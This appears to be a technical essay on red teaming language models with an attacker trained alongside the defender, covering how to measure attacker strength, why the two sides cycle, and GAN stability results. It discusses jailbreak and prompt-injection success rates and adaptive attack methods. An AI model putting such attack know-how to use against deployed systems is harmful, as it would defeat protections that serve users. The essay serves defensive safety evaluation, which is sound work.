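# Does an adversary trained alongside a model stay strong enough to test it?

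## What does it mean for the adversary to stay as strong, and how is that measured?

Red teaming means attacking a system to find its failures before someone hostile does. A red team testing a language model may try to draw out material that the developer forbids (a jailbreak). It may also plant an instruction in a web page, email or file that the model will read, so that the model drops its user's task and does something else (a prompt injection). People did most of this work at first. Developers now hand much of it to a second language model, the attacker, which they train to make the tested model, the defender, fail. They use the failures it finds to identify the defender's weaknesses and train it to correct them.

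The simplest source of attacks is a fixed collection, but it becomes a poor test once a model has trained on it. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), which describes the attacker OpenAI used to harden its model GPT-5.6, notes that such collections are small, so a model soon learns their particular patterns and stays vulnerable to attackers who adapt. *CoER* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports training a small open model against fixed prompt-injection templates with two common reinforcement learning methods, PPO and GRPO (GRPO scores each output against others written for the same prompt). The templates succeeded in 13.1 per cent of cases before training, and afterwards in 5.0 per cent with PPO and 6.2 per cent with GRPO. An attacker that revises its injections after seeing what the defender does succeeded in 41.3 per cent of cases before training, and afterwards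 in 31.0 per cent with PPO and 39.8 per cent with GRPO. Testing with the templates alone would therefore have overstated how much the training protected the model, especially with GRPO.

The proposed remedy is co-training, in which the developer updates the attacker and defender against each other in the same run. *MAGIC* (Wen, He and colleagues, 2026) alternates between training the two. With the attacker held fixed, the attacker disguises each harmful request, the defender writes several replies, a judge model scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring replies more likely. With the defender held fixed, the attacker writes several disguises for each request, and training reinforces the ones that worked. When the defender learns to resist one disguise, training rewards the attacker for finding another that works.

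The gains from co-training are real but uneven. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) reports a 17.33 per cent improvement in robustness over a defender trained against a static attacker. In the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, plain co-training cut the adaptive attacker's success rate to 28.1 per cent, three points better than PPO on the templates. Wen and colleagues found that a defender trained against a frozen attacker gave in to one set of jailbreaks less often than their co-trained defender (12.7 against 19.8 per cent), though it answered fewer harmless requests on a separate test (81 against 95 per cent). A moving attacker is worth training only if it keeps finding weaknesses in the defender.

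### The game

Write *S*(*a*, *d*) for the attack success rate, here the share of tasks on which attacker *a* makes defender *d* fail. Co-training aims at a defender that solves

minimise over *d*: the maximum over *a* of *S*(*a*, *d*).

The best response to a fixed defender is the attacker that does the most damage to it. The aim is to choose the defender whose best response does the least damage. A game is zero-sum if whatever one side gains, the other loses. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of strategies from which neither side gains by changing alone. In a two-player zero-sum game, each side's equilibrium strategy also gives it the best result it can guarantee, whatever the other side does.

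Real training games are only roughly zero-sum, because a defender could otherwise avoid losing by refusing everything. Wen and colleagues give the attacker the negative of the defender's reward plus a small term for correct formatting, and the defender's reward includes a penalty for refusing harmless requests. Zhang and colleagues give the defender 1 for finishing its task uncompromised, −0.2 for staying safe but failing the task, and −1 for being compromised. A fall in attack success is therefore hard to interpret without checking that the defender still does its tasks.

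Wen and colleagues use a strict version of the equilibrium, in which the defender must give its best reply to every possible prompt, not just do well on average against the prompts it receives. They prove that every reply at this equilibrium is safe if a safe refusal is always available. They also acknowledge that nobody can compute the equilibrium for a large language model, and that alternating updates only approximate it. The formula takes the maximum over all attackers, but the developer has only one, however strong or weak training has left it.

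The best-known earlier case of co-training comes from image generation. In a generative adversarial network, which Ian Goodfellow and colleagues introduced in 2014, a generator *G* turns random noise *z* into an image. A discriminator *D* receives either a real image *x* or a generated one and outputs its estimate of the probability that the image is real. The discriminator tries to raise, and the generator to lower, the sum

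average of log *D*(*x*) over real images + average of log(1 − *D*(*G*(*z*))) over noise.

The discriminator raises the sum by scoring real images near 1 and generated ones near 0, and the generator lowers it by producing images that score high. If the generator matches the real images exactly, the best discriminator scores every image at one half. Like the red-team attacker, the discriminator looks for faults. But the discriminator only grades, while a language-model attacker has to write something, so in that respect the attacker is closer to the generator.

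Self-play, the other precursor, covers several arrangements. DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess and Go by playing against itself. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, a single language model alternates between attacking and defending. Wallace and colleagues also use the term for an attacker that trains against a collection of separate defenders, all learning at the same time. The term is used whether or not the two sides share weights, although this affects what one can expect of them.

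### Three senses of "as strong"

An attacker may be strong in that it beats its current training partner, beats models it has never trained against, or finds nearly all the kinds of failure that exist. Simione and Nolfi (2019) make a similar distinction for competitive coevolution, in which two populations evolve against each other. They separate local progress (against current competitors), historical progress (against old ones) and global progress (against new ones), and report that experiments up to then had shown no long-term global progress. Their categories don't cover the range of failures found, which matters more in red teaming than in a contest with a single winner.

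In practice, an adversary can have one of these strengths without another. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) reports that its defender held up relatively well against its own attacker and calls this "expected", since the defender had trained against that attacker. An attacker can also keep succeeding while its attacks become less varied. In *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), the share of attack examples that put the request as a hypothetical rose from 16 to 56 per cent over six rounds of co-training, while the success of the training attacks held steady or kept rising.

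The distinction matters because a weak attacker is hard to recognise. An attacker that finds nothing may be poor, or it may be facing a safe model, and the result looks the same. In *Approximate Exploitability*, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020) trained a chess program solely to beat one frozen opponent, a version of AlphaZero that they had trained themselves. The program learned to beat a copy of the opponent saved after 50,000 batches of training data, but no copy saved at 100,000 batches or later. The opponent could beat the chess engine Stockfish at level 5 but at no stronger setting, so ways to beat it very probably existed, and a safety test run this way would have missed them. Timbers and colleagues attributed the failure to a missing learning signal, since the program never got a first win to learn from.

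### Why the success rate during training cannot settle it

The most obvious measure, the attack success rate over the course of training, is ambiguous because each side's score depends on an opponent that is also changing. The curve can be flat whether both sides are improving together, standing still or declining. Biologists and researchers in simulated evolution noticed this problem long ago and named it after the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who runs as fast as she can to stay in the same place. To measure progress despite this problem, *Tracking the Red Queen* (Cliff and Miller, 1995) proposed testing each generation's champion against the opposing champions of earlier generations.

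Suppose a developer carries out two separate training runs, A and B, and saves the attacker and the defender at three points in each. In both runs, the attacker's success rate against the defender saved at the same point falls from 40 to 25 to 10 per cent. The developer then tests the last attacker from each run against all three defenders from that run.

| Attack success, per cent (invented figures) | Defender 1 | Defender 2 | Defender 3 |
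|---|---|---|---|
| Both runs: attacker saved at the same point as the defender | 40 | 25 | 10 |
| Run A: last attacker | 80 | 45 | 10 |
| Run B: last attacker | 15 | 12 | 10 |

The developer saw identical curves during training in runs A and B, but only the attacker in run B got weaker. In run A, the last attacker broke the first defender twice as often as the first attacker did. It had improved, and its final score was low because the defender improved faster. In run B, the last attacker broke only 15 per cent of the time a defender that its predecessor had broken 40 per cent of the time.

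Run B does not show whether its defender has learned anything general. The developer could find out by testing the third defender against the first attacker. If that attacker still succeeded about 40 per cent of the time, the defender would have gained nothing against it, and the fall in the training curve would be due entirely to the attacker getting weaker.

An attack success rate also depends on how many tries the attacker gets. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, observe that the rate usually counts the goals an attacker reaches, and that the number of tries allowed per goal varies between studies. One published comparison reported a success rate of 89 per cent for a new jailbreak method and 31 per cent for an older one, but the new method had 392 sampled replies per request in which to succeed, while the older one had a single reply.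 An attack that works once in a hundred tries has a 98 per cent chance of working at least once in 392. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent undisguised harmful requests to a Llama 2 model fifty times each, at a setting that makes its replies highly random. For 83 per cent of the requests, at least one reply counted as a success.

Work on co-training varies in the same way. In one experiment, Wallace and colleagues define the rate as the share of test cases in which at least one attack succeeds, and plot it against the number of attacker queries. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* gives its attacker ten prompts per request and counts a success if any of them works. If each prompt had an independent 10 per cent chance of success, this rule would give a rate of about 65 per cent.

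Then there is the judge, usually another model, that decides whether an attack has worked. If *α* is the true success rate, the expected measured rate is

(share of real successes that the judge recognises) × *α* + (share of failures that it takes for successes) × (1 − *α*).

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that each fail half the time, scored by a judge that is right on 80 per cent of the replies from each. The measured failure rates are 46 per cent for one and 60 per cent for the other, because the judge makes different kinds of mistake on each. They are concerned with comparing different products, but successive defenders in a training run are different systems too. Training changes how a defender writes its replies, and if that changes the judge's mistakes, the curve can move even if the defender fails just as often.

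### Better measures

All the better measures hold something fixed. The fullest is the cross-play table, which tests every saved attacker against every saved defender. With attackers as rows and defenders as columns, the diagonal is the ordinary training curve. Each column shows whether later attackers do better against the same defender, and each row shows whether later defenders are better at resisting the same attacker. Wallace and colleagues made such a comparison for an instruction-following task, alongside their training curve.

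Man, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *FORK*, co-trained an attacker with a guardrail, a model that approves or blocks the actions of an AI agent, and saved four versions of the attacker and five of the guardrail. No attacker was best against every guardrail. The third did best against the three earliest guardrails, the second against the next, and the fourth against the last. A single ranking of the attackers would have hidden this. The comparison used 65 pairs of tasks, all of which were also used in training. Each pair is worth about 1.5 percentage points, so the smaller differences may be noise.

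Cross-play also reveals losses that the training curve doesn't show. In *Analysing co-evolution among artificial 3D creatures*, Miconi and Channon evolved two populations of simulated creatures that fought for control of a cube. They saved roughly every tenth champion from 500 generations, so playing all the saved champions against each other took about a hundredth as many contests as using every champion. In one run, an early champion could beat every sampled opponent from the other side's entire history. It was still replaced by a newcomer that did slightly better against the current opponent, and the newcomer then lost to opponents that the earlier champion could have beaten.

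A cross-play table is also limited because all its players come from the same run. Miconi and Channon liken judging by it to confusing training data with test data. When they tested champions against populations from a different run, the ranking changed. One population included champions that had beaten every opponent in their own run, yet it did worse overall than a population in which no champion had done so. In work on language models, Wen and colleagues tested their saved attackers and defenders against each other on 320 harmful requests and concluded that the game had settled towards an equilibrium. Qi, Wu and colleagues (2026) later reported in *DARWIN* that their separately built attacker succeeded over 92 per cent of the time against the defenders that Wen and colleagues had released.

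One way to measure an attacker's strength is to test it on held-out defenders, which are models that took no part in its training. *Learning to Attack and Defend* (2026) tests its attackers on three, from the Phi, Llama and Gemma families. Success against these models is good evidence that an attacker has learned more than the particular weaknesses of the model it trained against. It is weaker evidence of the attacker's strength against the model the developer cares about, since a held-out model may be easier to break.

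Attackers can be compared with one another by running them against the same frozen opponent. Zhang and colleagues took three attackers that had trained with different mixes of opponents and ran them against the same untrained base model, where they scored 58.2, 63.1 and 65.7 per cent. Because the target is the same, the differences in score come from the attackers, apart from chance and judge error. But the test measures only skill at exploiting that one model's weaknesses, and it can no longer separate attackers once several of them succeed nearly every time.

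None of these measures says how much the current attacker is missing. For that one needs the best-response gap:

gap(*a*, *d*) = (maximum over all attackers *a*′ of *S*(*a*′, *d*)) − *S*(*a*, *d*).

The gap is the difference between what the best possible attacker would achieve against defender *d* and what the current attacker *a* achieves. When the gap is near zero, a low success rate can be trusted. The idea comes from exploitability in game theory, which measures how far a player's result against its worst opponent falls short of what perfect play would guarantee. Because nobody can compute the worst opponent exactly in large games, Timbers and colleagues proposed training one instead. Their method freezes the player under test, so that it becomes a fixed part of the environment, and trains a new learner to beat it. In red teaming, the developer freezes the defender, trains a fresh attacker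 *f* against it, and estimates the gap as *S*(*f*, *d*) − *S*(*a*, *d*).

If a fresh attacker reached 35 per cent against the third defender in run A of the invented example, the gap there would be at least 25 points, and the attacker that had looked so healthy in cross-play would be missing most of what there was to find. The words "at least" matter. The fresh attacker is one of the attackers over which the formula takes the maximum, so it cannot do better than the maximum, and it may do much worse. If it finds nothing new, the true gap may be zero or may be large. (Both attackers need the same rules and the same number of tries, or the subtraction has no clear meaning.)

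In some games, the most an opponent could win against a given player is known exactly, so we can measure how far short a trained opponent falls. The opponents trained by Timbers and colleagues won between 86 and nearly 100 per cent of that amount in two small games, Leduc poker and Liar's Dice. In a much larger version of Texas hold'em, they won only 69 per cent of it against a player that called every bet, which is about as simple a flaw as a player can have.

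A strong attacker borrowed from elsewhere is no substitute for one trained to attack the model being tested. When Timbers and colleagues set a near-perfect Leduc poker player against a badly flawed one, it won only 30 per cent of the maximum possible. A player at equilibrium protects itself against every opponent, so it does not specifically target the mistakes of the one it faces.

The size of the gap also doesn't show how hard a weakness is to find. A strong chess player with one obscure losing line and a player that always resigns have the same exploitability, since a best response beats both every time. Timbers and colleagues therefore suggest recording how much training the new opponent needed before it began to win. In Go, their method learned to beat their AlphaZero player, but it took significantly longer as they gave that player more search per move. For a language model, a developer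 could similarly report how much training and how many queries a fresh attacker needs before its first success, alongside the success rate.

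## Why do two learners that chase each other go round in circles?

An attacker and a defender can each keep improving against the other's latest version and still return to strategies they have already used. The learning rule can cause this cycling when a good pair of strategies exists but the updates circle round it. The game itself can also cause it, if beating the latest opponent does not make a player better overall, however well each side learns. A developer needs to know which cause is at work, because a better optimiser may fix the first but cannot fix the second.

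### The learning rule

The simplest example has two players who each control one number. One chooses *x* and wants the product *xy* to be small, and the other chooses *y* and wants it to be large. The equilibrium is *x* = *y* = 0, since neither player can change a product of zero by moving alone. Suppose both follow their gradients at the same moment with step size *η*:

new *x* = *x* − *ηy*, new *y* = *y* + *ηx*.

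If *x* starts out positive, the second player raises *y*. A positive *y* makes the first player lower *x*, and because *y* is still large when *x* reaches zero, *x* carries on into negative numbers. Then *y* starts to fall, and the chase continues on the other side. The squared distance from equilibrium after one step is

(*x* − *ηy*)² + (*y* + *ηx*)² = (1 + *η*²)(*x*² + *y*²).

With *η* = 0.1, every step multiplies the squared distance by 1.01. After 100 steps it is 2.7 times its starting value, so the players are about 64 per cent further away than at the start. They complete a lap roughly every 63 steps. Smaller steps slow the outward drift but never stop it, because *η*² is always positive.

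In continuous time, with infinitely small steps, the drift disappears. The squared distance changes at the rate 2*x*(−*y*) + 2*y*(*x*) = 0, so the players follow a closed circle. A step of any nonzero length instead goes along the tangent to the circle and ends outside it, as Bailey, Gidel and Piliouras (2019) illustrate in *Finite Regret and Cycles with Fixed Step-Size via Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent*.

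They also show what happens if the players take turns, so that *y* responds to the new *x*. In this game the quantity *x*² + *y*² − *ηxy* stays the same from round to round, so the players keep circling on an ellipse instead of spiralling outward. For *η* = 0.1 the ellipse is nearly a circle, with its farthest point about 5 per cent further from the equilibrium than its nearest.

In the method of Wen and colleagues, the learners also take turns, but with many updates per turn. In the *xy* game, *n* steps in a row against a frozen opponent equal one step *n* times as long, and the orbit stays bounded only while that combined step is shorter than 2. With steps of 0.1, the players move outward again if a turn lasts more than 20 steps.

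### A GAN with two parameters

The same motion appears in about the smallest generative adversarial network (GAN) one can write down. Mescheder, Geiger and Nowozin (2018), in *Which Training Methods for GANs do actually Converge?*, call it the Dirac-GAN. Every real data point is the number 0. The generator always outputs one number, *θ*, and the discriminator gives any number *x* the score *ψx*, where a high score means that *x* looks fake. Each network thus has a single parameter. The discriminator tries to raise, and the generator to lower,

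*f*(*ψθ*) + *f*(0), where *f*(*t*) = −log(1 + *e*^(−*t*)).

At the equilibrium *θ* = *ψ* = 0, the generator reproduces the data and the discriminator gives every input the same score. If *θ* starts above 0, the discriminator makes its slope *ψ* steeper, which pushes the generator down towards the data. But the slope is steepest when the generator reaches the data, so the generator overshoots. The discriminator then reverses its slope, and the same thing happens from the other side.

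Close to the equilibrium, *f* is almost a straight line of slope ½, and the parameters change at the rates

d*θ*/d*t* = −½*ψ*, d*ψ*/d*t* = ½*θ*.

This is the *xy* game at half speed. Its coefficients form a matrix with rows (0, −½) and (½, 0), whose eigenvalues describe the motion. A negative real part means the parameters are pulled towards the equilibrium, a positive real part means they are pushed away, and an imaginary part means they rotate. The eigenvalues here are ±½*i*, with no real part, so the parameters rotate without any pull inward. The pull is missing because both diagonal entries of the matrix are zero, which means neither parameter affects its own rate of change, so nothing restrains a discriminator whose slope is already too steep.

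A gradient penalty supplies the restraint. It charges the discriminator for the squared slope of its score, which in this model is (*γ*/2)*ψ*², where *γ* sets the strength. The discriminator's rate of change becomes ½*θ* − *γψ*, and the eigenvalues become

−*γ*/2 ± √(*γ*²/4 − ¼).

Both eigenvalues now have a negative real part for any positive *γ*, so the orbit becomes an inward spiral. At *γ* = 1 the rotation disappears. Raising *γ* further slows convergence. At *γ* = 10 the weaker of the two pulls is only about 0.025, compared with 0.5 at *γ* = 1, because a discriminator this restrained hardly guides the generator.

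Mescheder and colleagues extend the result to larger networks, with the penalty applied either on real images (R1) or on generated ones (R2). Their proof applies when training starts close enough to an equilibrium, the learning rates are small enough, and the generator can reproduce the data exactly. They don't show that training will get near an equilibrium.

Reinforcement learning for language models often includes a similar-looking term, a penalty for moving away from a fixed reference model. This penalty should also damp rotation, but it pulls the attacker towards the reference model, which may be far from the equilibrium. It may therefore stabilise training by limiting how strong the attacker becomes.

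### Letting the adversary finish first

If two learners circle because each takes a small step in reply to the other's last one, an obvious remedy is to let one reply fully before the other moves. Li, Madry and colleagues tested this in *On the Limitations of First-Order Approximation in GAN Dynamics* (2018), using a problem small enough to compute the best reply exactly. The real data come from two bell curves of equal width, centred on −0.5 and 0.5. The generator controls the centres of two such curves, and the discriminator marks up to two intervals as containing more real than generated data.

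Li and colleagues started the generator from a grid of positions, with 120 random discriminators for each, and ran 3,000 updates. Training often failed when both the generator and the discriminator took ordinary gradient steps. In some runs the generator's two centres swung wildly and then merged into one (a small case of mode collapse), and in others they stopped at the wrong values. With the best possible discriminator at every step, the generator always reached the data, except when its two centres started in the same place and could not separate. They also proved that, with an optimal discriminator and small enough steps, the generator converges from essentially any starting point where the centres differ, so the failures in this problem came from the learning rule.

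This suggests that red teams should train the attacker close to a best response before each defender update. The argument for doing so is sound but limited. A defender that faces a best response at every step is directly minimizing the maximum of *S*(*a*, *d*) over all attackers, which is the minimax problem, and that maximum doesn't change as a function of *d* when the attacker changes. In the *xy* game, suppose *y* must stay between −1 and 1. The best *y* is then 1 when *x* is positive and −1 when *x* is negative, so the first player is minimizing the absolute value of *x*. By moving downhill, it gets within one step of zero and stays there.

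But the defender must still move in small steps. If *x* must also stay between −1 and 1, and both players jump to their best reply on each turn, they cycle endlessly from (1, 1) to (−1, 1) to (−1, −1) to (1, −1) and back to (1, 1). A schedule that trains each side until it stops improving, while the other is held fixed, comes close to this, so training both sides fully can bring the cycling back.

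Extra training doesn't guarantee a best response either. Li and colleagues found that gradient training often failed even when the discriminator took many more steps than the generator. They attributed this to "discriminator collapse". If one of the discriminator's intervals lies wholly where generated data outnumber real data, each step narrows it until it has no width, after which it can't widen again or affect the generator. Letting the generator anticipate five discriminator steps succeeded more often but still failed from many starting positions. A language-model attacker rewarded only for successful attacks could get stuck in a similar way, as the chess program of Timbers and colleagues did when it never found a first win. The number of updates doesn't show how close an attacker is to a best response, so a developer who wants to follow the rule should check the attacker against a freshly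 trained one.

The result also covers only the side that moves slowly. In the version of the *xy* game where *y* jumps, *x* settles near zero while *y* keeps switching between −1 and 1. Li and colleagues saw the same pattern near the solution, where the optimal discriminator varied wildly while the generator stayed roughly right. By analogy, a run could end with a robust defender and an attacker suited only to the defender's last small change, and that attacker would be a poor test of any other model.

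Sometimes no best response exists. In the Dirac-GAN, a discriminator facing any *θ* other than 0 can always gain by making its slope steeper. In other settings, an optimal discriminator can leave the generator with gradients too small to learn from. For language models, the rule is best read as a reason to give the attacker more updates than the defender, but it doesn't prove that the defender will converge.

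### Averaging and looking ahead

Other remedies keep both players' small steps but use them differently. One averages each player's positions over time. In the *xy* game with alternating steps, *y* rises by *η* times the current *x* in every round, so the average of *x* over *T* rounds is the total change in *y* divided by *ηT*. Since *y* stays bounded, that average shrinks towards zero, even though *x* never settles. *A Variational Inequality Perspective on Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) gives a general guarantee for bounded "monotone" problems, with an error that falls in proportion to 1/√*t* after *t* steps. These problems include games whose payoff is convex in the minimiser's parameters and concave in the maximiser's.

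Neural networks are outside that class, and *Optimistic mirror descent in saddle-point problems* (2018) notes that averaging then offers no tangible benefit. Averaging can fail because a network with averaged weights need not behave like an average of the original networks. One can instead keep the saved networks and choose among them at random. This is close to the idea behind fictitious play, an older method of learning from an opponent's whole history.

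In the extragradient method, each player works out where both would be after an ordinary step, computes its gradient there, and then applies that gradient from its original position. In the *xy* game, each step multiplies the squared distance from equilibrium by 1 − *η*² + *η*⁴, which is 0.9901 for *η* = 0.1. After 100 steps the players are about 39 per cent closer to equilibrium, whereas ordinary simultaneous steps would have taken them 64 per cent further away.

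Optimistic methods get a similar effect with less computation by using past gradients to predict the next one. Each player takes twice its current gradient step and subtracts its previous one. *Training GANs with Optimism* (2017) proves that the players themselves, not just their averages, come close to equilibrium in games like *xy* with any number of parameters. *Interaction Matters* (2018) shows that they can do so exponentially fast.

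*Optimistic mirror descent in saddle-point problems* extends the convergence result to a wider class of problems, which it calls coherent, but we can't assume that a game between two language models belongs to that class. According to *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), games between neural networks are usually neither convex nor concave in the required way, and alternating gradients can cycle or stop at points that are not equilibria. Red teaming adds noise because reinforcement learning estimates each gradient from a sample of attacks. A method that relies on small differences between successive gradients may therefore amplify sampling error.

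### How stable GANs are now

In practice, engineers have largely solved the problem for images by combining several kinds of restraint. In *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!*, Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025) built R3GAN, a simple GAN that omits most of the tricks used in earlier designs. They score each generated image relative to a real one, which works against mode collapse, and apply both gradient penalties, R1 and R2. They prove that either penalty alone makes training converge near an equilibrium. Yet in a test on images of 1,000 kinds, training with R1 alone soon diverged, and varying the penalty's strength from 0.1 to 100 did not help. With both penalties, training was stable and the model produced all 1,000 kinds.

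Huang and colleagues explain that early in training the networks are far from equilibrium, where a penalty on real images does little to control the discriminator on generated ones. The guarantee is local, so it does not cover this stage of training. On a standard set of face photographs, R3GAN had a Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) of 2.75, compared with 3.78 for the widely used StyleGAN2. FID measures how far generated images differ statistically from real ones.

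R3GAN used convolutional networks. Later work moved to transformers, the type of network behind language models, with mixed results. Hyun, Lee and Heo (2025), in *Scalable GANs with Transformers*, trained four sizes stably and reached an FID of 2.18 on ImageNet at 256 by 256 pixels. They had to lower the learning rate in proportion to the increase in network width, and their second-smallest model diverged when trained at the rate that suited the smallest. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Flow Models*, could not get a standard transformer GAN to converge at any of the three penalty strengths they tried, and its FID was still above 170 after 20 passes through the data. Adding a term that favours moving each noise sample as little as possible lowered the FID to about 54, and longer training of a larger model eventually reached 2.38.

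Lin and colleagues instead attribute the instability to the fact that many generators would match the real images equally well, each pairing noise with images in its own way. The adversarial objective doesn't favor any of them, so the generator keeps drifting. This resembles cycling because the parameters never settle, but the generator need not lose any skill. An attacker could similarly drift between equally effective phrasings of one attack.

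Nowinowski and Krawiec (2026), in *Self-Distilling Generative Adversarial Networks*, return to averaging but make the average part of training. Engineers usually keep a running average of the generator's weights and use it only for the finished product. In the Dirac-GAN, the average follows a narrower orbit, but the circling continues. Nowinowski and Krawiec penalise the generator for producing images that differ from those of its running average. They prove that in the Dirac-GAN, any positive penalty of this kind makes training converge to the equilibrium if it starts nearby. Because the average moves with the generator, the penalty falls to zero at the equilibrium and doesn't shift that equilibrium, unlike a penalty tied to a fixed reference model. On the face photographs, the penalty improved one existing GAN's FID from 3.90 to 3.15 but made a transformer-based one's slightly worse, from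 2.17 to 2.27.

Not all of these methods transfer to red teaming. The R1 and R2 penalties limit how steeply the discriminator's score changes with small changes to an image, and the generator learns by following that slope. A language-model defender receives words and a reward from its opponent, so there is no such slope to limit. Anchoring a model to its own running average and lowering the learning rate for larger models don't depend on images, so they seem more likely to transfer.

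### When the game itself is circular

All these methods try to make learning settle. In some games, though, even a perfect learner goes round in circles if its only aim is to beat the latest opponent. Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, illustrate this with the disc game. A player is a point inside a circle, and the score of player *v* = (*v*₁, *v*₂) against player *w* = (*w*₁, *w*₂) is

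*v*₁*w*₂ − *v*₂*w*₁.

A positive score means *v* wins. The score depends on how far both points are from the centre and on the angle between them. The best reply to any opponent is the point on the rim a quarter-turn clockwise from it.

Suppose the circle has radius 1 and training starts with player A at the rightmost point. Each new player is the exact best reply to the one before, so B is at the bottom, C at the left and D at the top. The table gives the score of the player in each row against the player in each column.

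| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| **B** | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| **C** | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| **D** | −1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Each newcomer beats its predecessor by the largest possible margin, so a developer who looked only at the latest match would see a win every time. But D, the third newcomer, loses to A by the same margin, and the best reply to D is A again. Every player's average score against the whole disc is zero, so no player is better than another overall.

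Games like this are non-transitive. In a transitive game, each player has a rating and the score is the difference between the two players' ratings, so anyone who beats the latest opponent must have a higher rating than all the earlier ones. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that every game of the type they study is the sum of a transitive part and a cyclic part. Self-play works well in chess and Go because those games are mostly transitive. In two resource-division games with a large cyclic part, the final player from self-play did worse than the groups of players that the paper's other methods produced.

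The disc game has an equilibrium at the centre, which draws with everyone. The score is built from products like *xy*, so damping or looking ahead could bring a learner to rest there. A defender would be safe at the centre, but an attacker would be useless because the centre never beats anybody. The near-perfect poker player in the tests by Timbers and colleagues had a milder form of this weakness, since it won so little from a badly flawed opponent. Stability is therefore a doubtful goal for an attacker meant to find faults.

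Red teaming can go in circles if learning to resist one kind of attack weakens the defender's resistance to another, because attackers can then benefit from returning to old methods. Returning doesn't help them if the defender can keep every defence it has learned. In the guardrail experiment of Man and colleagues, no saved attacker was best against every guardrail. This is consistent with a partly cyclic game, but doesn't establish a cycle on its own.

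### Telling the causes apart in a real run

Balduzzi and colleagues assume that both players choose from the same set of strategies, and they exclude GANs for that reason. A developer can get round this by treating the attacker and defender saved at the same moment as one player. The score of pair 1 against pair 2 is then

*S*(*a*₁, *d*₂) − *S*(*a*₂, *d*₁),

the success rate of the first attacker against the second defender, minus that of the second attacker against the first defender. All the numbers come from the cross-play table. If later pairs consistently beat earlier ones, the run is not cycling, even if the weights never stop moving or the attacks keep changing their wording. If pair 2 beats pair 1, pair 3 beats pair 2 and pair 1 beats pair 3, the run has a cycle, but the table doesn't reveal whether better learning would have avoided it.

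To find out whether the learning rule or the game causes the cycle, the developer can use fresh attackers to estimate the best-response gap at several points around it. A large gap would suggest that the learning rule is the cause, as in Li and colleagues' two-curve problem. If the gaps are small throughout, and fresh defenders trained against the frozen attackers do no better than the saved ones, both sides were probably already close to their best responses. The cycle then comes from the game, and the developer needs to change the opponents each side trains against.

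Changing the step size is a check that takes less compute. In the *xy* game with simultaneous steps, halving it from 0.1 to 0.05 doubles a lap from about 63 updates to 126, and the players end each lap 17 per cent further out instead of 37. In the disc game with perfect replies, a lap takes four opponents whatever step size the learner used to find them. A change in the cycle's length and width with the step size therefore suggests that the learning rule is the cause, whereas the game is the more likely cause if a lap always takes the same number of fully trained opponents. Making the run settle would be weaker evidence of the cause, since damping can bring a learner to rest in the disc game too.

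All of these tests need more data than a training curve does, because showing a cycle takes at least three separate wins, each by a larger margin than chance would produce.

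## What happens when one side gets too far ahead?

An attacker and a defender can cycle through strategies only while each still learns from the other. If one side wins nearly every time, learning can stop. Training compares attempts that did better with attempts that did worse, so it has nothing to compare when every attempt ends the same way. Researchers who simulate evolution call this disengagement. It can stall the winner as well as the loser, because the winner's results no longer vary either.

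### A discriminator that is too good

In the original theory of GANs, the discriminator is trained as close to its best as possible before each generator update. The generator would then reduce the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a measure of the statistical difference between generated and real images. In *Towards Principled Methods for Training Generative Adversarial Networks*, Arjovsky and Bottou (2017) explain why, in practice, the generator's updates get worse as the discriminator gets better.

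Most arrangements of pixels look like static, and realistic images form something like a thin sheet within the space of possible pictures. A generator that expands a short list of random numbers into a large picture can also reach only a thin sheet of that space. Two such sheets almost never coincide over any appreciable area, just as two curves drawn on paper usually cross at points instead of running together. A discriminator can therefore score practically every real image 1 and every generated one 0, with a score that is flat around almost all of them. The generator learns from the slope of that score, so it learns nothing where the score is flat.

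The divergence has the same defect. In the Dirac-GAN, it is log 2 whether the generator's output *θ* is 5 or 0.001. It drops to zero only at *θ* = 0, so the generator isn't rewarded for getting closer.

Arjovsky and Bottou prove that if a discriminator's scores and slopes are within *ε* of a perfect one's, the generator's gradient is smaller than *Mε*/(1 − *ε*), where *M* depends on how strongly the generator's output responds to its parameters. They also trained an image GAN for 1, 10 or 25 passes through the data, froze the generator and trained a new discriminator, which sometimes reached perfect accuracy in fewer than 50 updates. In one case the generator's gradient shrank by a factor of 100,000 over 4,000 updates. The gradient did not vanish in Li and colleagues' two-curve problem because bell curves overlap everywhere, so even the best discriminator gave the generator a usable direction.

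Goodfellow and colleagues had already proposed a partial fix, changing the generator's loss from log(1 − *D*) to −log *D*. Suppose the discriminator gives a generated image a 0.001 probability of being real. If *s* is the raw score behind that probability, the first loss has a slope of only 0.001 in *s*, while the second has a slope of 0.999. The generator's signal becomes about a thousand times larger, but so does any error in it. When Arjovsky and Bottou treated the discriminator's remaining errors as independent noise, the generator's updates had infinite variance and no preferred direction. They concede that this assumption is too strong, but in their experiments the gradients did grow larger and more erratic as the discriminator improved, and following them made the images worse. *Stabilizing Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019), a survey, also reports that the new loss eases the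 vanishing gradient but causes more oscillation.

A better fix is to measure something that changes gradually. Arjovsky and Bottou suggest adding noise to both the real and generated images so that the two sets overlap. They also suggest an alternative, the Wasserstein distance, which is the least total movement needed to turn the generated data into the real data. In the Dirac-GAN example, this distance is the absolute value of *θ*, so every step towards the data reduces it.

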